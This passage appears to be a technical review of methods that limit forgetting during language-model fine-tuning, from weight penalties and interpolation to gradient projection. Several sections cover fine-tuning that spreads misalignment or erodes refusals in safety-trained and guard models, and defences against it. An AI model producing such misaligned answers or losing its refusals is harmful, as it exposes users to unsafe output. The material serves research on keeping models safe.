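where θ are the weights, θ₀ their starting values and λ the strength of the penalty. In a direction where the new task's loss has curvature h, training now stops after h/(h + λ) of the distance. With λ = 1, it goes 99% of the way if h is 100 and 1% of the way if h is 0.01, so the penalty mostly removes movement that the new task hardly needs. Early stopping works similarly. After T steps, plain gradient descent has gone 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the way, which is again further in steep directions.

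Neither formula takes account of the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does so by weighting the penalty:

new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is weight i's diagonal entry in the old task's Fisher information matrix. For example, suppose two weights each have to move by 1 to fit the new task. The new task's curvature is 1 for both weights, and the old task's curvature is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second.

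| Method | Movement of first weight | Movement of second weight | Improvement on new task (%) | Damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.05 |
| L2-SP or early stopping | 0.35 | 0.35 | 58 | 0.63 |
| EWC | 0.91 | 0.09 | 58 | 0.08 |

L2-SP amounts to less training here. EWC achieves a better trade-off because it has information about the old task.

That information is hard to get for a language model. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, weight all parameters equally because people use these models for so many tasks. They add that equal weighting could do about as well as Fisher weighting in experiments by Li, Grandvalet and Davoine. EWC also ignores interactions between parameters. If the old outputs depend on the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same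 amount leaves those outputs unchanged, but EWC penalises this as heavily as raising both.

### Anchoring evolution strategies

A distance penalty has a clearer purpose in evolution strategies, where random noise accumulates in directions that don't affect the reward. In these directions h is close to zero, so even a weak penalty can remove most of the drift with little loss of performance on the new task. Gradient training moves much less in these directions, so the penalty has less drift to remove.

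*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had blamed forgetting on this drift, which it put at 1,000 times that of GRPO. In response, Schweighofer and colleagues developed Anchored Weight Decay (AWD). After each ordinary step, it pulls the weights part of the way back:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

where α is the step size. If each step takes back 0.5% of the displacement, the squared length of the random walk levels off at about the value it would otherwise reach after 100 steps. A second version, the L1 version, moves every weight back by the same fixed amount and resets any weight that has drifted less than that.

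The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200 arithmetic puzzles and tested it on six other tasks. The table shows averages over three runs, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain on puzzles | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 noisy copies per step | 45.3 | −5.2 |
| 30 copies, AWD | 43.8 | −1.0 |
| 30 copies, AWD (L1 version) | 44.3 | −0.9 |
| 128 copies | 48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | 48.4 | +0.3 |

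AWD reduced the gain on the puzzles by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Cognizant's own summary, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), slightly overstates the result by describing performance on the new task as fully preserved. Using 128 copies gave better results on both measures but takes about four times as much computing, while AWD adds 1% to 2% to the running time. The size of AWD's benefit is uncertain because the average loss without it varied greatly between the three runs. A stronger penalty kept the old scores stable but reduced learning. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the new task no longer suffers.

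They also argue that the forgetting is a temporary drift. In one run they plot, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and then recovered completely. But across three runs of the same experiment, the final HellaSwag score averaged 8.2 points below the original, so a developer can't count on recovery.

Even with AWD, the weight updates were about ten times as long as GRPO's, yet the model's outputs on old tasks shifted by a similar amount. On the puzzles themselves, GRPO changed the outputs much more than evolution strategies did, but it caused less forgetting than the version of evolution strategies with 30 copies. The KL law of Shenfeld and colleagues would predict the opposite. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that nobody has established either weight distance or KL divergence as a general predictor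 of forgetting.

### Penalties on outputs and features

A KL penalty limits the change in a model's outputs instead of its weights. Training minimises

new-task loss + λ × KL divergence between the trained and original models

usually measured on the training examples, since these are at hand. A feature-distance penalty replaces the divergence with ‖x − x₀‖², where x and x₀ are the activations of the trained and original models.

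In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested both penalties as defenses for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, in separate runs. They aimed to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects while still letting the model learn the narrow task, harmful or not.

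They compared the penalties with three defences that do not limit the size of the update:

- adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
- telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- mixing in 5% of harmless conversations, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does

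To measure the downside for legitimate customers, the team also trained models on three harmless tasks: algebra with swapped operators (a plus sign might mean multiplication), reading questions in Faroese, and school maths taught by reinforcement learning. The first two columns of the table show averages over the four harmful datasets, and the algebra column shows an average over three levels of difficulty. All figures are percentages.

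| Defence | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Harmful answers on the trained subject | Swapped algebra | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 | – |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| "Evil" instruction | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
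| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

The KL penalty tested by Kaczér and colleagues removed 92% of the misalignment on other subjects but also 46% of the narrow learning. That looks better than weakening all the effects of training equally. But an answer counted as misaligned only if its alignment score fell below 30 out of 100, so a modest overall shift could have moved many answers above the cutoff. The study didn't include a run with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, which would have shown whether the penalty does more than reduce training.

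With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped algebra. A penalty measured on the training examples works against the change the customer wants, most strongly when the original model finds the right answer unlikely. At a strength of 0.1, though, the penalty should not have made learning impossible. If the original model comes first in the divergence, the combined loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 91%. If the trained model comes first, the loss is lowest at a probability of about 68%, even for a token to which the original model gave a probability of one in a million. The model may have needed more than one pass through the data, in which case part of the harm is slower learning. In the Faroese task, which was also new to the model, the penalty did no harm.

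The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength the team tried, from 0.01 to 1. It was probably too weak to constrain the model, so this result is little evidence for or against the idea.

The selected data prevented nearly as much misalignment as the "evil" direction did, without reducing what the model learned. The data provide examples of behaviour to keep, which a limit on the size of updates cannot do. In a model with 32 billion weights, however, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment more, from 30.3% to 2.8%, compared with 4.5% for the selected data. The school maths results average three runs, but the other scores come from single runs.

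### Restricting the form of the update

LoRA (W = W₀ + γBA) limits the number of directions in an update but not its length. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning and found what its title states, but later results have been mixed. In protein and DNA experiments by Wang, Shi and colleagues, for example, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

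Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, compared LoRA and its variants with orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which trains a rotation R and computes

W = W₀R

A rotation changes the directions of vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them, so W keeps the singular values of W₀. To save memory, R rotates the inputs in separate blocks, and larger blocks allow more freedom. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 50,000 maths solutions. They measured general ability as the average score on three tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table shows changes in percentage points.

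| Method | Qwen, maths | Qwen, general | Llama, maths | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | +15.3 | −12.7 | +6.3 | −13.2 |
| SFT, LoRA rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | −3.6 | −16.5 |
| SFT, LoRA rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 | −2.7 | −15.5 |
| SFT, OFT blocks of 32 | +11.6 | −2.6 | +3.0 | −12.3 |
| SFT, OFT blocks of 64 | +10.9 | −11.0 | +1.7 | −13.3 |
| GRPO, all weights | +12.3 | +1.7 | +2.2 | −0.8 |

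In Qwen, rank-8 LoRA learned less than half as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. In Llama, it learned less and forgot more. OFT with a block size of 32 beat LoRA in both models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that OFT often gives the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

But doubling OFT's block size in Qwen quadrupled the loss of general ability without improving the maths. Most of that difference came from the factual questions. The original model scored 26.4% on them. OFT scored 24.7% with blocks of 32 but 2.8% with blocks of 64, while reasoning scores were almost the same. A model is unlikely to lose nearly all its facts and keep its reasoning. The general tests allowed only 1,024 tokens, whereas training answers could be up to 8,192, so some models may have started to reason at length and run out of tokens. Since the team ran each setting once, chance could also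 explain part of the difference.

The learning rates also limit the comparison. Huang and colleagues used a rate four times as high for all the restricted methods as for full fine-tuning. GRPO on all weights used a fiftieth of the SFT rate. When Padmanabhan and colleagues adjusted the rate for full fine-tuning, it did slightly better than LoRA on every test. *PEFT-Arena* shows that OFT can improve on LoRA at the same rate, but it leaves open whether OFT improves on full fine-tuning at a lower rate.

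The OFT results also bear on Jin and colleagues' theory that rotation of the singular directions causes forgetting, because OFT only rotates. Huang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning across 20 models. After they undid the best-fitting common rotation, the remaining distortion had a correlation of 0.71 with forgetting. Forgetting seems to depend on whether representations keep their positions relative to one another. A feature-distance penalty penalises a harmless common rotation like any other movement.

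### Shrinking an update after training

A developer who has kept the original weights can also move a finished model part of the way back:

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ_tuned − θ₀)

Wortsman and colleagues introduced this interpolation in 2022 as WiSE-FT, to keep fine-tuned image models accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. It requires no further training, so trying several values of α takes little computation beyond testing each one.

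Huang and colleagues found that SFT often overshoots: a model partway back towards the original combines new and old abilities better than the final model. When they scaled Qwen's OFT update back to a setting of 0.4, the model's maths score rose from 46.9% to 48.1% and its general score from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the original model's 47.0%. After medical training, the same setting raised the general score from 42.4% to 48.2% without lowering the medical score.

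For OFT, the rotation itself was scaled, because a point on the straight line between two rotations is not a rotation. For instance, the point halfway between the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71, while a rotation would keep the length at 1. At a setting of 0.3, scaling the rotation gave 45.8% on maths and 48.6% on general ability, compared with 43.9% on both for scaling the weights.

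Versions saved earlier in training did not perform as well as the interpolated models, so the team concludes that early stopping cannot reach the best trade-off. If so, interpolation can reach trade-offs outside the single curve described by trajectory lock-in. But the team lowered the learning rate gradually until the end of training, so it was still high when the earlier versions were saved. A separate, shorter run with a complete learning-rate decay would be a fairer test of training less.

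### Filtering the update

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose DG-Hard, which keeps some directions of an update at full strength and removes the rest. They split each matrix's update into singular directions:

ΔW = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The method then deletes every direction whose strength sᵢ is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.86 times the median strength, so if the median is 0.1, only directions stronger than 0.286 are kept. The factor of 2.86 comes from random matrix theory, which gives the greatest strength that pure noise should produce. In one of Llama's matrices, only 30 of 3,072 directions were kept.

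The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least three points. The team compared DG-Hard with halfway interpolation, LoRA and an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σ |θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| to the loss. In the table, 100% means either that no damage remained or that the model kept all the gains of full fine-tuning. The first column is calculated from the team's scores for each task.

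| Method | New-task gain kept (%) | Damage repaired or avoided (%) | Gains on other benchmarks kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 88 | 81 | 73 |
| Halfway interpolation | 89 | 76 | 56 |
| L1 penalty | 94 | 79 | 39 |
| LoRA | 78 | 86 | 5 |

Halfway interpolation repaired almost exactly 75% of the damage, as the quadratic rule predicts, and kept more of the new-task gain than predicted. In the most extreme case, medical training cut Qwen's score on school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%. Interpolation brought it back to 85.9%, and DG-Hard brought it back to 81.6%.

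The error margins on damage are four to five points, too wide to separate DG-Hard, interpolation and the L1 penalty. DG-Hard leads because it keeps more of the gains on other benchmarks, but those gains may not reflect new abilities. Qwen's HellaSwag score rose from 50.6% to 87.8% after training on medical questions. The model more likely learned the expected form for multiple-choice answers than acquired common sense. Keeping that improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the model forgot less.

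Comparing updates of equal length shows more about the effect of their direction. For Qwen trained on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, Abro and Tahir adjusted DG-Hard and interpolation so that each left an update half as long as the original. DG-Hard scored 89.3% on the puzzles and interpolation scored 85.7%. The two were about equal on school maths, but interpolation restored more of the lost ability on science questions, with 81.7% against 75.3%. So DG-Hard's filter changed which abilities the model kept, without clearly improving the trade-off between the new task and the damaged abilities. Interpolation at other settings might have come closer to DG-Hard on the puzzles, but Abro and Tahir tried only the halfway point, and each result comes from one training run.

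They argue that DG-Hard works because the weak directions it deletes are random noise left over from training, and that this noise causes the damage. Chen and colleagues, however, found that random noise harms models much less than fine-tuning updates of the same length. If deleting the weak directions repairs a model, their effect is probably not random, even if their strengths are distributed like those of a random matrix. Palit and colleagues did the reverse, removing only the strongest direction of each update, and also recovered old facts. The two edits may repair different kinds of damage. Both also shorten the update, which by itself should help.

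DG-Hard also restored some refusals. Llama refused 88.0% of harmful requests before training on the pronoun puzzles, 75.5% after training and 84.0% after filtering. Abro and Tahir did not run the safety tests on interpolated models, so the recovery may have come only from shortening the update.

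## Can updates be steered away from what must be kept?

A shorter update usually does less harm but also teaches the model less. A developer could instead try to remove only the part of each training step that would disturb an old behaviour. The main technique is projection, which removes the part of a step that lies along chosen directions and keeps the part perpendicular to them.

### How projection works

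Suppose we want to keep a model's answers to general questions while training it on something else. Projection takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of general questions and compute the gradient for each.
2. Find a few perpendicular directions of length 1 that span most of these gradients, and write them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. At every training step, replace the new task's gradient g with

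g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Uᵀg measures how far g extends along each protected direction, and U(Uᵀg) is the part of g that lies in those directions. In the earlier two-input example, protecting x₂ turns the step (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which is a multiple of the update that fitted x₁ without changing the output for x₂.

If an old output's gradient lies within the protected directions, it has no overlap with g′, so a step along g′ leaves that output unchanged to first order. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that g′ also improves the new task fastest among all steps of equal length that have no overlap with the protected directions.

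Protection slows learning when the two tasks overlap. If the gradient g has a cosine of c with the protected space, a projected step makes 1 − c² times as much progress as an ordinary step at the same learning rate, which is 64% when c is 0.6 and 19% when c is 0.9.

Which gradients are protected also matters. Protecting the gradients of individual answers removes the damage that the quadratic rule predicts for those answers. Protecting only a dataset's average gradient does not remove it, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average.

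Farajtabar and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient descent in 2019. It stores the gradients of a model's outputs on old examples and keeps new steps perpendicular to them. Each stored gradient is as large as the model, or 16 gigabytes for eight billion weights at 16 bits each. In 2021, Saha and colleagues proposed gradient projection memory, which instead stores the main directions of each layer's inputs. For a layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs, each direction takes only 4,096 numbers. If U holds these directions, the update ΔW(I − UUᵀ) gives zero for every old input within their span.

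### Estimating old directions from the weights

Cosentino's method, PLATE, needs no old data because it estimates the directions from the weights. Training builds the rows of a weight matrix largely out of the inputs the model sees, so input directions to which the rows barely respond were probably rare in the old data. PLATE limits each layer's update to

ΔW = BAQᵀ

Q contains these weak input directions, B selects output rows that closely resemble other rows, and training changes only A.

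Cosentino trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1. LoRA and PLATE both gained about 13 points on mathematics, but LoRA lost about 16 points on instruction following and PLATE lost almost none. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a lower rate for LoRA might have closed part of the gap.

An experiment on a small digit classifier supports the choice of Q. Replacing Q with random directions, or with the directions the rows respond to most, raised forgetting from 0.2% to between 1.5% and 2.4%. Choosing the output rows at random barely changed forgetting. In a related digit experiment, an ordinary penalty on distance from the starting weights preserved the old task about as well as PLATE did, but training with that penalty failed on a language model with three billion weights.

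*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* also needs no old data. It adds this penalty for each weight matrix:

λ ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

Uₖ and Vₖ hold the k strongest output and input directions of the original matrix W₀, so the penalty discourages changes to how the strongest inputs affect the strongest outputs. The penalty disappears when k = 0 and becomes the ordinary distance penalty when k covers all directions. The researchers set k to 768 and trained three models on maths solutions. The table shows average scores on six maths tests and six other tests.

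| Model | Maths, before | Maths, SFT | Maths, with penalty | Other, before | Other, SFT | Other, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty prevented about half of the loss in the larger Qwen model and a quarter in the smaller one. Llama had no average loss to prevent.

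Despite the method's name, its penalty doesn't cover every rotation. In the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), setting k = 1 protects only the top-left entry. The update with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) rotates both directions by 13° but leaves that entry unchanged, so the penalty is zero. The researchers did measure less rotation, perhaps partly because they examined groups of up to 512 directions, and the penalty does cover rotations of these groups within the protected 768.

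### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its unaligned base model. They treat this difference as a safe direction and penalise movement off the line it defines:

new-task loss + λ ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where C projects the update onto that line. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples, mostly news articles to classify by topic, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. On average, AsFT cut unsafe replies from 43.1% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy on the news task by half a point. With no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B produced only 2.4% unsafe replies, against 1.6% with AsFT, so that experiment says little about damage from harmless data.

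It is also unclear whether the safe direction matters. The cosine between this direction and updates from harmful data averaged about 0.0006. If C projects onto a single line, more than 99.9999% of such an update's squared length lies off that line, so penalising that part is almost the same as penalising the whole length. As a control, Yang and colleagues penalised only movement along the line. This didn't reduce unsafe replies, but it left nearly all of the update unpenalised. A comparison with an ordinary distance penalty would be more informative.

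Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting either weights or activations alone is not enough. (They are not the Peng group that described the safety basin.) If a layer's input h and weights W both change, its output before the activation function changes by approximately

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

Limiting ΔW controls only the second term. Keeping Δh small on sampled prompts controls the first term, but the weight update can still change outputs on other prompts.

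But if every layer's update gave exactly zero on the old inputs, as in Cosentino's proof, the first term would vanish too. The argument for two constraints therefore holds only if protection is incomplete. This method applies projection only to the matrix that produces each feed-forward block's output, and even there the projection is approximate.

Peng and colleagues collect the inputs to these matrices while the safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, and restrict updates to directions in which those inputs hardly vary. They also use a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusals, and penalise changes in those features on harmful prompts. The table shows percentages averaged over three tasks: judging film reviews, classifying news and solving school maths problems.

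| Model | Unsafe, SFT | Unsafe, AsFT | Unsafe, coupled constraints | Task accuracy, SFT | Task accuracy, AsFT | Task accuracy, coupled constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 33.7 | 24.2 | 85.8 | 74.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 29.5 | 10.1 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 91.6 |

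AsFT lowers accuracy much more here than in its own paper. The two teams' set-ups clearly differ, since ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on school maths reached 23.8% in one and 70.8% in the other. Some of the baselines may also have been poorly tuned. For example, the coupled constraints raised Mistral's accuracy on medical questions from 64.5% to 90.7%, though a safety constraint has no obvious way to improve medical knowledge.

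### Projecting safety training away from general abilities

Safety training can damage a model's general abilities, so Sun and colleagues protect those abilities while teaching the model to refuse. They compute one average gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples about truthfulness, then remove the components along both directions from each safety update. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples.

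| Training | Safety on harmful requests | Short factual questions | Instructions followed | General knowledge, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety examples | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| With gradient projection memory | 86.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 | 73.0 |
| With the two directions removed | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

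Removing two directions recovered most of the performance lost on these general tests and lowered safety by about three points. Mixing in general data weakened the safety training much more.

However, the paper's overall score exaggerates the benefit. It averages the percentage change on ten tests, which gives projection 39.1 and ordinary safety training 33.9. The whole lead comes from the factual questions, where the model always answered fewer than 4% correctly. Without those questions, projection would average 42.5 and ordinary training 46.2.

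### Choosing which weights may change

Freezing weights is a special case of projection in which each protected direction is a single weight. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues estimate how much each row of the feed-forward output matrices contributes to answers on MMLU. They then train only the least important rows, with the same number in every layer.

One experiment compared LoKI and LoRA for training Llama-3.1-8B to call software tools. LoKI reached 58.9% accuracy and LoRA 58.3%, but scores on six general tests fell by an average of 1.2% of their original value with LoKI and 16.1% with LoRA. The LoRA model came from the dataset's creators, so its training settings may have differed.

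In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to rate how well a text answers a query. Training 10% of the rows lowered its general scores by 8.9%. Choosing the least important rows without balancing the layers increased the drop to 30.5%, and choosing the most important ones increased it to 39.0%. Spreading the changes evenly across layers therefore mattered more than avoiding important rows. Wang and colleagues don't report a test with random rows spread evenly across layers, which would show how much their importance estimates add. Training 30% of the rows reduced the drop to 0.5%, but that run also used a 60% lower learning rate.

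### What the methods cost

| Method | Needed besides the new-task data | Extra computing or memory | Effect on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATE | Nothing | One calculation from the weights before training | Learns less than LoRA when very few weights are trainable |
| Rotation-preserving penalty | Nothing | 6% more GPU time, 63% more peak memory | No average loss on maths |
| AsFT | The unaligned base model | Storage for the weight difference | 0.5 points lower in its own tests, 4 to 13 in the later comparison |
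| Coupled constraints | Harmful prompts and about 100 million tokens for the autoencoder | Autoencoder training, projection matrices and extra prompts at each step | Average accuracy within 1 point of SFT |
| Projected safety training | 200 examples for each protected ability | 61% more time, 11% more input tokens | About 3 points less safety in the example above |
| LoKI | A sample of MMLU questions | About 10 seconds per question, once for each model | Similar to or better than LoRA |

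For the coupled constraints, storing a full projection matrix for each layer of Llama-3-8B would take 6.6 billion numbers, almost as many as the model has weights. Storing only the directions to remove could take far fewer.

AsFT also has a version for developers who don't have the base model, which uses harmful data to find directions to avoid. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this version left 9.0% of replies unsafe, compared with 3.2% for the standard version.

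### When the protected directions move

Gradients change during training, so a projection computed once can become outdated. If every step is perpendicular to the original protected directions U, the total update is too, so the weights don't move along those directions. But this doesn't help if the sensitive directions rotate during training, as the theory of Springer and colleagues allows.

The optimiser can also undo the projection. Adam's first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, so it turns the projected gradient (0.64, −0.48) into a step along (1, −1). This step is no longer perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), the direction it was meant to avoid. Developers can prevent this by projecting the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient. PLATE avoids the problem because its update keeps the form BAQᵀ whatever values A takes.

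The most direct remedy is to recompute U during training. Sun and colleagues compared different intervals between recomputations using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Directions recomputed | Safety on harmful requests | Short factual questions | Instructions followed | General knowledge, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
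| Never | 65.1 | 1.5 | 60.8 | 74.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

A fixed projection did not protect performance on the factual questions, which favors recomputing the directions. But the MMLU score was highest when the directions stayed fixed, and instruction following showed no clear pattern. Frequent recomputing also improved safety. The first-order theory doesn't explain this, because removing part of a step should slow learning of the new task.

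Another possible remedy is a penalty that limits activations. Peng and colleagues found that projection and this penalty each reduced unsafe replies, and that combining them worked best in all four models. But when they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ in a separate test, unsafe replies rose from 35% to 68% even with both constraints, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. The constraints therefore still need a reasonably low learning rate.

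### When old and new behaviour share directions

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest directions in an update served both safety and useful skills. If this holds for the directions a projection protects, the model must either learn less or lose some of its old behaviour. Peng and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to constrain activations too, and their method barely reduced accuracy on the new tasks. That suggests the model could learn these tasks without the protected directions. But accuracy could fall further on a task whose gradients overlap more with refusals, so the result doesn't show that safety is separable in general.

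Protecting activations can fail as well. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on harmless instructions. One of them, WildGuard, went from refusing 7 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing 1, even though its last layer still separated harmful from harmless prompts as clearly as before. Two groups of activations can stay as far apart as before while both move towards compliance, so preserving that separation does not guarantee the right response.

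Fine-tuning reduced refusals in another guard model, Granite Guardian, from 17 of 20 prompts to none. Hossain and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on activation changes along directions that distinguish harmful prompts. They kept those directions fixed but updated their relative importance every 50 steps. The model then refused 15 of the 20 prompts, which shows that the penalty can help, although 20 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

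### Behaviour that nobody sampled

A projection protects the sampled behaviour and anything else that shares its directions. Sun and colleagues tested this by protecting helpfulness and truthfulness separately during preference training. The model answered 1.9% of the factual questions correctly when they protected only the helpfulness direction, compared with 3.2% when they protected only the truthfulness direction. For each direction, 50 examples gave results broadly similar to 200, so the range of behaviours sampled probably matters more than the number of examples.

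Protection outside the sample is uncertain. On AdvGLUE, which tests whether a model can handle deliberately altered sentences, Qwen's score fell by 8.1 points after safety SFT, and projection recovered only 0.2 of them. When preference training followed SFT, the score fell by 10.6 points, and projection recovered about half of them.

Deriving the protected directions from the weights avoids choosing samples, but it doesn't guarantee that every behaviour is covered. The rotation-preserving penalty recovered only 0.2 of the 2.7 points the larger Qwen model had lost on a safety benchmark, and 0.9 of the 5.9 points the smaller one had lost. In Llama, it raised the safety score slightly above the original.

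LoKI provides some evidence that protection can extend beyond the sample. Its importance estimates came only from MMLU, but Llama also kept its coding ability and most of its instruction following. However, the six general tests did not include refusals, and Wei and colleagues had found that freezing the weights most important for refusals gave Llama-2 little protection. A developer who uses LoKI would therefore still need to test refusals separately.
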